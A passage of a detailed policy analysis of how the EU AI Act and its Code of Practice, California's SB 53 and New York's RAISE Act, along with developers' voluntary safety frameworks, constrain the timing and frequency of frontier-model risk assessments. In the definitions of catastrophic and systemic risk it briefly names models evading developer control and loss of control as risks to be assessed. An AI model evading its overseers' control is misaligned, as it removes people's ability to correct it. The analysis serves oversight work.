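# Legal Limits on When and How Often Developers Must Assess Frontier AI Models

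## Which rules apply to which developers, and what legal force do they have?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers assess them for severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. Each assessment covers one version of a model, so it becomes less informative once the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools. An assessment finished after the model's public release comes too late to inform the decision to release it. For years developers decided for themselves when to run these assessments and how often to repeat them.

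Three instruments now bear on when and how often developers assess their frontier models. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details duties under the EU AI Act. California has SB 53, and New York has the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The three cover different developers, differ in legal force, and create different kinds of duty. A law can require a company to assess a model, to report the assessments it has made, or only to describe how it assesses models.

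### The EU: a binding article and a voluntary code

Article 2 of the AI Act makes the Act binding on any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. This happens once per model, so a duty triggered by it does not recur when the developer releases an update, unless the update amounts to a new model.

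The Act's duty to assess severe risks applies only to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is tied to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In practice, training compute largely determines which models are covered, because the Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it, according to a guide to these laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

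Article 55 requires developers of the models it covers to carry out evaluations that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Both duties are legally binding, but neither clause sets a date or interval for assessment or names an event that requires a new one. A developer relying on Article 55 alone would know that it must assess risks arising as early as development, but would have to set its own schedule.

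Article 55 also fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, the definition would exempt a model during development, a phase that Article 55 explicitly mentions. METR takes the Act to cover a model that "is or will be deployed in the EU". This is probably the most workable reading, and it means the duties apply during development if the developer intends to release the model. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that a company trains purely for its own use, with no plan to release it.

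The Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the timing that Article 55 lacks. Developers that sign it commit to write a framework that sets out how they assess and reduce severe risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories also commit to complete a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, repeat it in certain circumstances, and report the results to the AI Office in a Model Report.

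The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a "voluntary tool", which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act this summer, states in a recital that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. European harmonised standards do give one under Article 55, as far as they cover the duty in question, so a developer who follows such a standard counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. A signatory that follows the Code has good evidence of compliance but no such presumption. A signatory that skips one of the Code's measures has broken a commitment, but its legal compliance still depends on whether it has met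 Article 55.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under the Act to give a code general validity across the Union by approving it through an implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and a code still does not apply to companies that have not signed it.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, and the others are IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the small number of companies whose models carry systemic risk, so it affects fewer companies than the list suggests. xAI signed only that chapter and has to show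 by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is the best-known company missing from the list. Three of the leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are also missing.

A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Kodama and Chen (2026) quote the Commission's guidelines on this in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, an earlier edition of METR's guide. The Commission expects a non-signatory to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. It also warns that a non-signatory may face more requests for information and for access to run evaluations throughout a model's life.

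The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory could still defend a different testing schedule, such as testing when capabilities increase rather than at set intervals as the Code does, but it would have to justify that schedule from scratch to a regulator that already has the Code's schedule for comparison.

### The EU dates after the 2026 amendments

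The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Office first used that power on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers.

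The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement was due to start. It delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but it did not change Article 55 or the dates for general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe also concludes, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, that obligations that already applied to these models were not suspended or deferred.

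The one real concession for older models dates from the original Act. Developers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Until then, a developer could sell a model from early 2025 in the Union without having to do the assessment that its newer models require.

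### California: SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model can be classed as having systemic risk under EU law and still fall outside SB 53. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications after the original training run, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later.

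Most of the requirements that affect the timing of assessments apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A fast-growing company can therefore enter the category at the start of a new year without changing its models.

Smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, but theirs need only cover details such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They do not have to publish a framework or summarise a risk assessment, and the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only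 large developers.

The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
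- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It is much narrower than the definition of systemic risk. For example, the Code also requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents would not meet the Californian test, however large the total.

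SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count. Use by the company's own staff does not count either, although the definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from such internal use. A model can also be deployed under SB 53 before it is placed on the EU market. If a developer releases a model in the United States in March and in the EU in September, the Californian release duties fall due in March and the European ones in September.

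### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in a version that required more of developers before release than the final law does. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is now chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. It repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with a new one, much of it copied from California's law. Commentary from 2025 is therefore likely to describe provisions that never took effect.

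New York's thresholds now match California's, at 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in revenue for a large frontier developer. Before the amendment, New York defined large developers by compute rather than revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The two states also define "catastrophic risk" and "deploy" the same way. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. California's SB 53 has no such clause, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may therefore reach beyond California's borders. New York also forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement's listed contents are addresses, owners and contact persons, with no mention of risk assessments.

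California and New York list nearly the same framework topics, almost word for word. But a Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Morrison Foerster calls the two states' framework requirements identical, while METR treats the difference in wording as a real one, and the text supports METR's reading. A developer that writes only that it tests its models "regularly" would have more trouble defending that sentence in New York.

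### Assessing, reporting and describing

Suppose a developer trains a new model and never checks whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the law requires an assessment, the developer has broken the law by not doing one. If the law only requires developers to report their assessments, this developer has nothing to report, and a regulator would have to argue that the duty to report implies a duty to assess. A duty to describe one's assessment practices is weaker still, because a developer that does little assessment may satisfy it by saying so accurately.

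All of these duties occur in the three instruments, in different places:

| Duty | AI Act, Article 55 | The Code, for signatories | SB 53 and the RAISE Act, for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Yes, with no dates or intervals | Yes, at times the Code sets or has the signatory define | Not in express terms |
| Report | Serious incidents | Model Report to the AI Office; serious incidents | Public transparency report; summaries of internal-use assessments to a state office; critical safety incidents |
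| Describe | No | Framework, which goes to the AI Office | Framework, which the developer publishes |

The entry for the state laws under "assess" differs from many summaries of those laws. Kodama and Chen, for instance, write that SB 53 requires large developers "to assess and manage" catastrophic risks. The statute's wording is less direct. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy", and its transparency report must summarise the assessments it conducted under that framework. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which allows for there being none. In its findings, the California Legislature gave its aim as "more transparency" and added that safety would depend in part on developers taking due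 care.

METR answers this in discussing a similar Illinois law, SB 315. It argues that because the law requires a developer to publish the assessments its framework calls for and their results, the assessments themselves must be mandatory. The same reasoning applies to California and New York, whose provisions have the same form. The argument is fairly convincing that a large developer must do at least some assessment of its models. A framework without any assessment could hardly cover the topics the statutes list, and both states require the developer to comply with its published framework.

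The argument is much less useful for determining timing. Even if the state laws imply that some assessment must exist by the time the transparency report is due, they do not specify how recent it must be, which version of the model it must cover, or when the developer must repeat it. Those points depend on what the developer wrote in its own framework.

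## How much choice over timing did voluntary safety frameworks leave?

Before the EU and the two states set rules, any limits on when developers assessed their models came from frameworks that the developers wrote and published voluntarily. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found clauses on the timing or frequency of evaluations in nine of the frameworks, but none in those of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA.

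Governments encouraged voluntary safety frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such frameworks, and four more signed later. The signatories also agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, but the commitments set no interval between assessments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine approaches to governing frontier AI from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the commitments among the two least demanding. It suggests that they reflect negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

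The clauses discussed here come from frameworks that predate 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. They are historical because the companies have since revised or supplemented the frameworks, for example with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### Numerical triggers and effective compute

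Several early frameworks tied testing to growth in "effective compute", which accounts for both training compute (the number of operations a developer uses to train a model) and improvements in method. If a developer trains a new model with twice as many operations as its last one, and its new algorithms need only half as many operations to reach the same performance, the new model has four times the effective compute of the last.

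In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a K-fold increase in effective compute means the improvement on relevant tasks that the company would get by training the older model with K times the compute. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* used a similar measure and equated a sixfold increase in effective compute with roughly a 2- to 2.5-fold increase in model size.

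The companies picked different multiples:

- OpenAI, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023, promised evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". This included whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.
- Google DeepMind, in version 1.0, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold increase and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.
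- Anthropic, in version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, promised a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed in that way. A model met this standard if it had four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

These multiples translate into rough intervals. Anthropic estimated in the same policy that the compute behind frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to May 2024, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of about 2.8, so effective compute grew nearly twelvefold a year. If growth is steady, a trigger set at a multiple of m is reached every 12 × ln(m) / ln(11.8) months. A developer keeping pace with the frontier would therefore pass OpenAI's trigger slightly less often than every three months, Anthropic's about every seven and DeepMind's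 about every nine.

Effective compute mainly tracks pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It leaves out much of what developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning a model on narrower data or connecting it to tools. Anthropic had no metric for the gains from this later work, so it measured them in calendar time.

Even a numerical trigger left Anthropic some choice over timing. The company planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets of its own choosing, called the measurement an open research question, and reserved the option to replace the metric. After a model hit a trigger, Anthropic would "ideally" finish testing and make its decision within about a month.

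Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), first published in February 2025, used raw compute instead. It required initial tests for any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities. California later chose the same number for SB 53. Microsoft planned to revisit the figure because developers were finding ways to improve models without more pre-training, such as letting a model compute for longer while it answers.

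### How numbers gave way to "regularly"

Google DeepMind was the first of the three to drop its multiple. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (4 February 2025), the company said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. It would assess risks before and during training "where appropriate", which is close to the Seoul wording. Version 2.0 removed the numbers at about the time they were due to take effect, since Version 1.0 had aimed for implementation by early 2025.

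OpenAI did the same on 15 April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) contains no compute trigger and omits the monthly risk report that, under the 2023 version, a dedicated team was to send to the company's leadership and board. Anthropic kept its numbers but had already relaxed one in October 2024, lengthening the interval for improvements after pre-training from three months to six.

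The other frameworks covered a similar range. Meta, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver all had frameworks by March 2025, when METR (2025) published an earlier edition of its survey. Naver aimed to evaluate its models quarterly, or earlier if performance had increased sixfold. Amazon promised evaluations "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before deploying new frontier models.

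A company may well have tested more often than its framework promised. But outsiders can only tell that a test is late if they have a date or a number to compare it with, and by the spring of 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave them one.

### Five choices over timing

A developer's discretion over timing comes down to five choices:

- **Release:** must it finish an assessment before it releases a model?
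- **Development:** must it assess a model while still training it, and at what points?
- **Repetition:** how often must it assess the same model again?
- **Changes:** which changes to a model, or to the way people can use it, call for a new assessment?
- **Rewriting:** may it change its own rules on the other four?

Four of the frameworks answered these questions as follows.

| Choice | Anthropic, v2.2 (May 2025) | OpenAI, v2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, v2.0 (February 2025) | Microsoft, v1 (February 2025) |
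|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Comprehensive assessment if the model is "notably more capable" | Automated tests of every covered model | Approval of a safety case if the model has reached a danger threshold | Initial tests of every model in scope |
| Development | Same triggers as at other times | At an "appropriate checkpoint", if forecasts point to severe risk | "Where appropriate" | During and after pre-training |
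| Repetition | After six months' worth of improvements | No interval | "Regularly" | At least every six months |
| Changes | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Significant changes in deployment conditions; unexpectedly large gains in capability | "Exceptional" increase in capabilities | No list of changes; the six-month cycle covers fine-tuning and tools |
| Rewriting | Board approves, in consultation with an external trust | Leadership decides; board can reverse | Company may change its approach over time | Company discusses improvements every six months |

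OpenAI required automated tests on every covered model before deployment, which looks like the firmest promise about release. But a deployment was covered only if it had "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report did not address. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided doubtful cases.

Google DeepMind required a safety case only for models that had reached one of its danger thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument that a developer has reduced a model's risks far enough. The company had to approve it before "general availability", but not before a preview release with significant restrictions on who could use the model. For models that could help with cyberattacks, Anthropic promised "either pre- or post-deployment testing", which explicitly allowed it to test them after release.

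Tests during development are usually run on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. OpenAI would choose a checkpoint to test only if its own forecasts and threat models suggested that the model might pose a severe risk before release. Meta ran its initial evaluations on "a first checkpoint", according to METR. Microsoft's clause was the clearest. It called for one test during pre-training and another after it, but a test at any point in a run lasting months would count as "during".

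OpenAI's framework set no interval for repeating tests. It applied to new or updated deployments and to significant changes in how the company offered an existing model. If OpenAI changed neither a model nor how it offered it for a year, the framework scheduled no further test, even if users had meanwhile found much better ways of getting results from the model. OpenAI promised only to monitor such techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed". Microsoft repeated its initial tests at least every six months, as well as the deeper assessment for models that had already gone through one.

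A commitment to test a model when its capabilities change can easily become circular. OpenAI had to test incremental updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but it might discover such an increase only by testing. Amazon avoided this problem by promising to re-evaluate a model before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities", as METR quotes it. The company can predict whether an update could do this before it has any results. Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a fuller one was due. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, sometimes let a comparison replace in-depth testing. If its model scored lower on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that was definitively below a danger threshold, G42 would presume that its own was below the threshold as well.

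None of the four companies needed anyone else's permission to rewrite its rules. Anthropic constrained itself the most. Its board had to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and the company had to publish the new text, with a log of the changes, before it took effect. It also promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI's leadership made the final decisions on the advice of a group whose members it appointed, though the board could overrule the leadership. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

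### Two episodes from 2025

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that carries out multi-step research on the internet, for Pro subscribers before publishing its report on the tool's capabilities and safety tests. In that report, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had carried out "rigorous safety testing" and the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework before the Pro launch. If so, the results were available in time to inform the decision to release, although outsiders could not read the report until people were already using the tool. The 2023 version of the framework, which then applied, set no deadline for publishing results, so the delay did not breach it.

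In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still described the limits on development from its 2023 framework. It replaced that framework in April, right before releasing its o3 model, as the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes. The new version made automated tests the standard requirement before each deployment. Slower work, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get dangerous results from a model) and laboratory studies, would follow when the Safety Advisory Group wanted more evidence.

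OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also planned periodic "deep dives" to check that the automated tests were reliable. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the pace of releases helped determine which tests OpenAI treated as standard, even though test results are supposed to help decide whether a release goes ahead.

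### Should developers have this discretion?

Anthropic's experience with its original three-month interval is the best evidence for giving developers discretion over timing. Anthropic found that the interval forced teams to "prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing", which held back better methods.

A hurried test can miss much of what a model can do. Commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in the company's testing, meaning that the tests had not brought out the model's full abilities. The employee added that better testing was unlikely to have changed the conclusion because the model was so far below the danger thresholds. As models get closer to those thresholds, one thorough assessment every six months may be more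 useful than two shallow ones.

Fixed triggers also go out of date. A company that had tied all its tests to pre-training compute in 2023 would have missed many of the gains OpenAI was getting from reasoning by 2025. Intervals can waste effort, because the schedule is the same whether a model has changed a great deal or barely at all. CSIS adds that a company may prefer a flexible framework because of its products and business model, without wanting to do less on safety.

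These are good reasons to update triggers and avoid very short intervals, but much weaker reasons to have no interval. Anthropic moved to six months when three proved too short, and Microsoft also chose six. A developer can also combine frequent, simple tests with an occasional thorough one, as both companies did, which addresses most of the concern about wasted effort.

Google DeepMind also made a technical argument for a known interval in its first framework. It designed its "early warning evaluations" to sound an alarm before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. A model that doesn't set off the alarm must therefore be more than a sixfold increase away from that level. If the company tests again by the time effective compute has grown sixfold, the model cannot have reached the dangerous level unnoticed, but it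 could have if the company waits for a tenfold increase.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework kept a warning for when a model might reach a danger threshold before the next round of tests, but no longer gave the interval between rounds. The company reserved the option of testing more often if progress made the safety margin too thin, and outsiders could not tell whether the margin was wide enough to begin with.

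An unchanged model can also become more dangerous as people learn to get more out of it. OpenAI accepted this when it called any single round of testing "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in real use. Testing at fixed intervals will eventually detect this added danger, but a rule that requires a new test only when the developer changes something will miss it.

Some commitments were also too vague to break. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected to Anthropic's promise to "routinely" check whether a comprehensive assessment was due, and argued that the company should simply commit to doing one at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that they did not understand the complaint, presumably because the policy already had a six-month trigger.

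The critic is right on the narrow point that the policy gave no date for the check itself. If Anthropic checked a model five months after its last comprehensive assessment and next checked it at eight months, it could finish the new assessment in the ninth month and still argue that it had followed the policy. A requirement to assess models "regularly", with no interval specified, is far harder to break than this one.

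The most general objection is that the same people decide when to test and when to release. At OpenAI, the leadership made the final decision on deployment, and at Anthropic, the chief executive shared it with the officer responsible for the policy. A delay hurts the company most when a rival is about to release a competing model, which is also when the company is most tempted to interpret a vague timing clause loosely. One company cannot fully solve this with better drafting, because a developer that delays a model for another month of tests may lose customers to one that does not. A rule that applies to all large developers would remove much of that disadvantage.

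## Must a risk assessment be finished before a model is released?

A developer that has signed the EU Code must finish a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market, and must hold the model back if it finds the risks unacceptable. California and New York set a deadline for developers to report publicly on their assessments, but neither state expressly requires an assessment before release. New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025 but repealed it nine months later.

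### What signatories must finish

The deadline is in Measure 1.2 of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories commit to a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and to another after certain later changes. A full assessment has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks from the model. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
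2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If not, add safeguards and start again from step 1.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model, and then assess again. The same applies if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. For example, a developer that plans to connect its model to new tools in April, and expects those tools to make a risk unacceptable, must reduce that risk and reassess before releasing the model in March.

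The Code removes some of the freedom that the voluntary frameworks left. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to test for cyber risks after release, which would now be too late. Google DeepMind's framework required a safety case before general availability but not before a restricted preview. A preview for European customers would probably place the model on the market, because the AI Act's definition covers any commercial supply, paid or free. The Code lists staged access, starting with vetted users, among its example safeguards. A signatory can still begin with a small group of customers once it has finished the assessment.

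The signatory also chooses what level of risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how it uses them to decide this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers thus set their own tolerance for risk, but argues that having to define the tiers in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. That is true of a developer that doesn't change its framework, but the Code allows updates and sets no waiting period between an update and the next release.

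A finished assessment does not have to be recent. The Code sets no maximum age for test results and lets a signatory reuse any part of a model's earlier assessments that is "still appropriate". It also requires a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The drafters evidently expected developers to test a model and then keep improving it before release. If a developer tests a copy in January and trains the model for another three weeks, it can keep the January results, provided its margin is wide enough to cover the likely gains. However, the assessment has to cover the most advanced versions of the model, including any with few or no safeguards, so a developer cannot test only a weaker version and release a stronger one.

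Outsiders may find it hard to tell how old the test results are, because the Code's long list of contents for a Model Report does not mention test dates. A description of "how the evaluations were conducted" could include them, but the AI Office may have to ask.

A non-signatory such as Meta has to follow only Article 55, which does not require assessment before release. But a company that assessed a model's risks only after releasing it would have trouble persuading the Commission that its method was adequate.

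### The 15-day delay covers the report only

A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model. Measure 7.7 lets the signatory send the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report "without delay" and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

The assessment itself gets no such extension. Measure 7.7 postpones only "providing the AI Office with a Model Report", and Measure 1.2 has no matching exception. The contents of the interim report confirm this. It must include:

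- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins used
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators
- anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new way of improving capabilities

A developer that was still running its main tests could not honestly write the first of these.

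The developer can submit the supporting evidence up to three weeks after release. This evidence includes the complete test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Until the AI Office receives it, the office may have the developer's conclusion without the data needed to check it.

The drafting is slightly untidy, because the opening of Commitment 7 has signatories "creating" the Model Report before release, while Measure 7.7 lets them hand it over afterwards. On a strict reading, the complete report would already exist on release day, so there would be little need for an interim version. The drafters more likely meant to give developers time to write up and approve the details, since they introduced the delay "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model".

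They did not define good faith or say whether a signatory must ask for the delay in advance. Asking in advance would be sensible, because if the AI Office refused only after the release, the signatory would have a model on the market and an overdue report.

A developer can submit its report on the day of release and still be on time. The Code does not give the AI Office a period to review the report before release, nor does it require the Office's approval. The developer must finish its assessment before release, but it also decides whether the result is good enough.

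### Twenty business days for testing

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, since a developer could otherwise meet the deadline for an assessment by rushing the testing. The Code's example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods is "at least 20 business days", or four working weeks.

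The 20-day figure is guidance. Signatories commit to allowing time that suits the risk and the method, and the words "for example" and "most" allow for a shorter period. But the Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a signatory that allowed ten days would need a reason connected with the tests. For instance, it might be rerunning automated tests it had already debugged on its previous model. A rival's launch date would not be such a reason. A laboratory study of how much a model helps novices could easily need more than 20 days.

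Kodama and Chen describe the guidance as recommending at least 20 business days of access before release. The guidance is slightly less strict, because it lists access to the model and time for the work separately, and the time includes designing tests, which a team can start before the model is ready. A team could therefore spend the first week preparing and have access to the model for the other three. Planning for 20 business days of actual access is still safer, because it would be hard to argue that this was too little for an ordinary test.

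Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, and must give them adequate time by the same standard. Outside and internal testers can work in parallel, so a developer that already has an evaluator need not extend its schedule. A developer that cannot find one may proceed without independent testing, but only after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A developer that starts without an evaluator should therefore plan for about eight weeks, four to search and four to test.

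That is a long time for a company that releases a new model every month or two. OpenAI cited its faster pace of releases when it made automated tests its standard requirement in April 2025. The Code partly allows for this pace by requiring less work for models that are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

### Models that are no riskier than an earlier one

Appendix 2 of the Code allows a signatory to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model may qualify on cyber offence but not on biological weapons.

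The reference model must either have passed a full assessment, with its Model Report received by the AI Office, or have been placed on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. In either case, the signatory must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code presumes that a developer knows its own models well enough. For another company's model, it presumes this only if the signatory has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. G42's earlier practice of comparing public benchmark scores with a rival's would usually not qualify for that presumption.

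The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models, such as a new architecture or weaker safeguards, that it could expect to increase the risk materially.

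A smaller, cheaper version of an existing flagship model might well meet the conditions. A new flagship advertised as better at coding and biology would have trouble meeting the second one for the risks that matter most.

Passing saves work, but the developer must still identify the risks, test the model and decide whether the risks are acceptable. The only pre-release step that the Code expressly waives is testing by outside evaluators, although its principle of proportionality also supports a less detailed assessment for a less risky model.

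The rule also allows an exception to finishing the whole assessment before release. For example, a developer may release a small model without outside testing because it resembles an approved one. If researchers later discover that the approved model is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. During that time, the small model can stay on the market with an incomplete assessment, unless the discovery also shows that its own risks are unacceptable.

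The option of using models from before July 2025 is the weakest part of the scheme because some of those models never had a full assessment. This option matters less each month because fewer new models score as low as those older models did.

### What the states require by release day

California and New York have almost identical rules on timing. Under section 1421 of New York's General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," the deployment of any new frontier model. The same deadline applies when it deploys an older model that it has substantially modified. A large frontier developer's report must summarise:

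- the assessments of catastrophic risks from the model "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps the developer took to follow its framework for that model

A developer can put all this in its system card, the document that most large developers already publish with a new model. "Concurrently" means that the developer can publish the report at the same moment as the model, so the public may have no chance to read it first. But the developer cannot publish it later, and the states have no equivalent of the EU's 15-day delay.

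In February 2025, OpenAI gave its Pro subscribers access to deep research before it published the system card. Doing this now would break California's law if the tool counted as a new or substantially modified frontier model.

The state rule also makes the EU delay less useful for keeping results private. A company that releases a model in the US and the EU on the same day has to publish a summary of its results that day, and the AI Office can read it. The report must include the model's release date, but the states do not require the summary to give the dates of the assessments, so a reader may not learn whether the developer tested the model a week or five months before release.

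### Does a duty to report imply a duty to assess first?

Even if the state laws imply that a large frontier developer must assess its models at some point, it is unclear whether the developer must finish assessing a particular model before releasing it. The statutes support two readings.

On the broader reading, the law requires an assessment before each release. The report must summarise assessments of risks "from the frontier model", which suggests the model being released, not its predecessor. The framework must cover how the developer reviews assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", and a developer cannot review an assessment it has not done. If the report is due by release and must contain results, the developer must have them by then.

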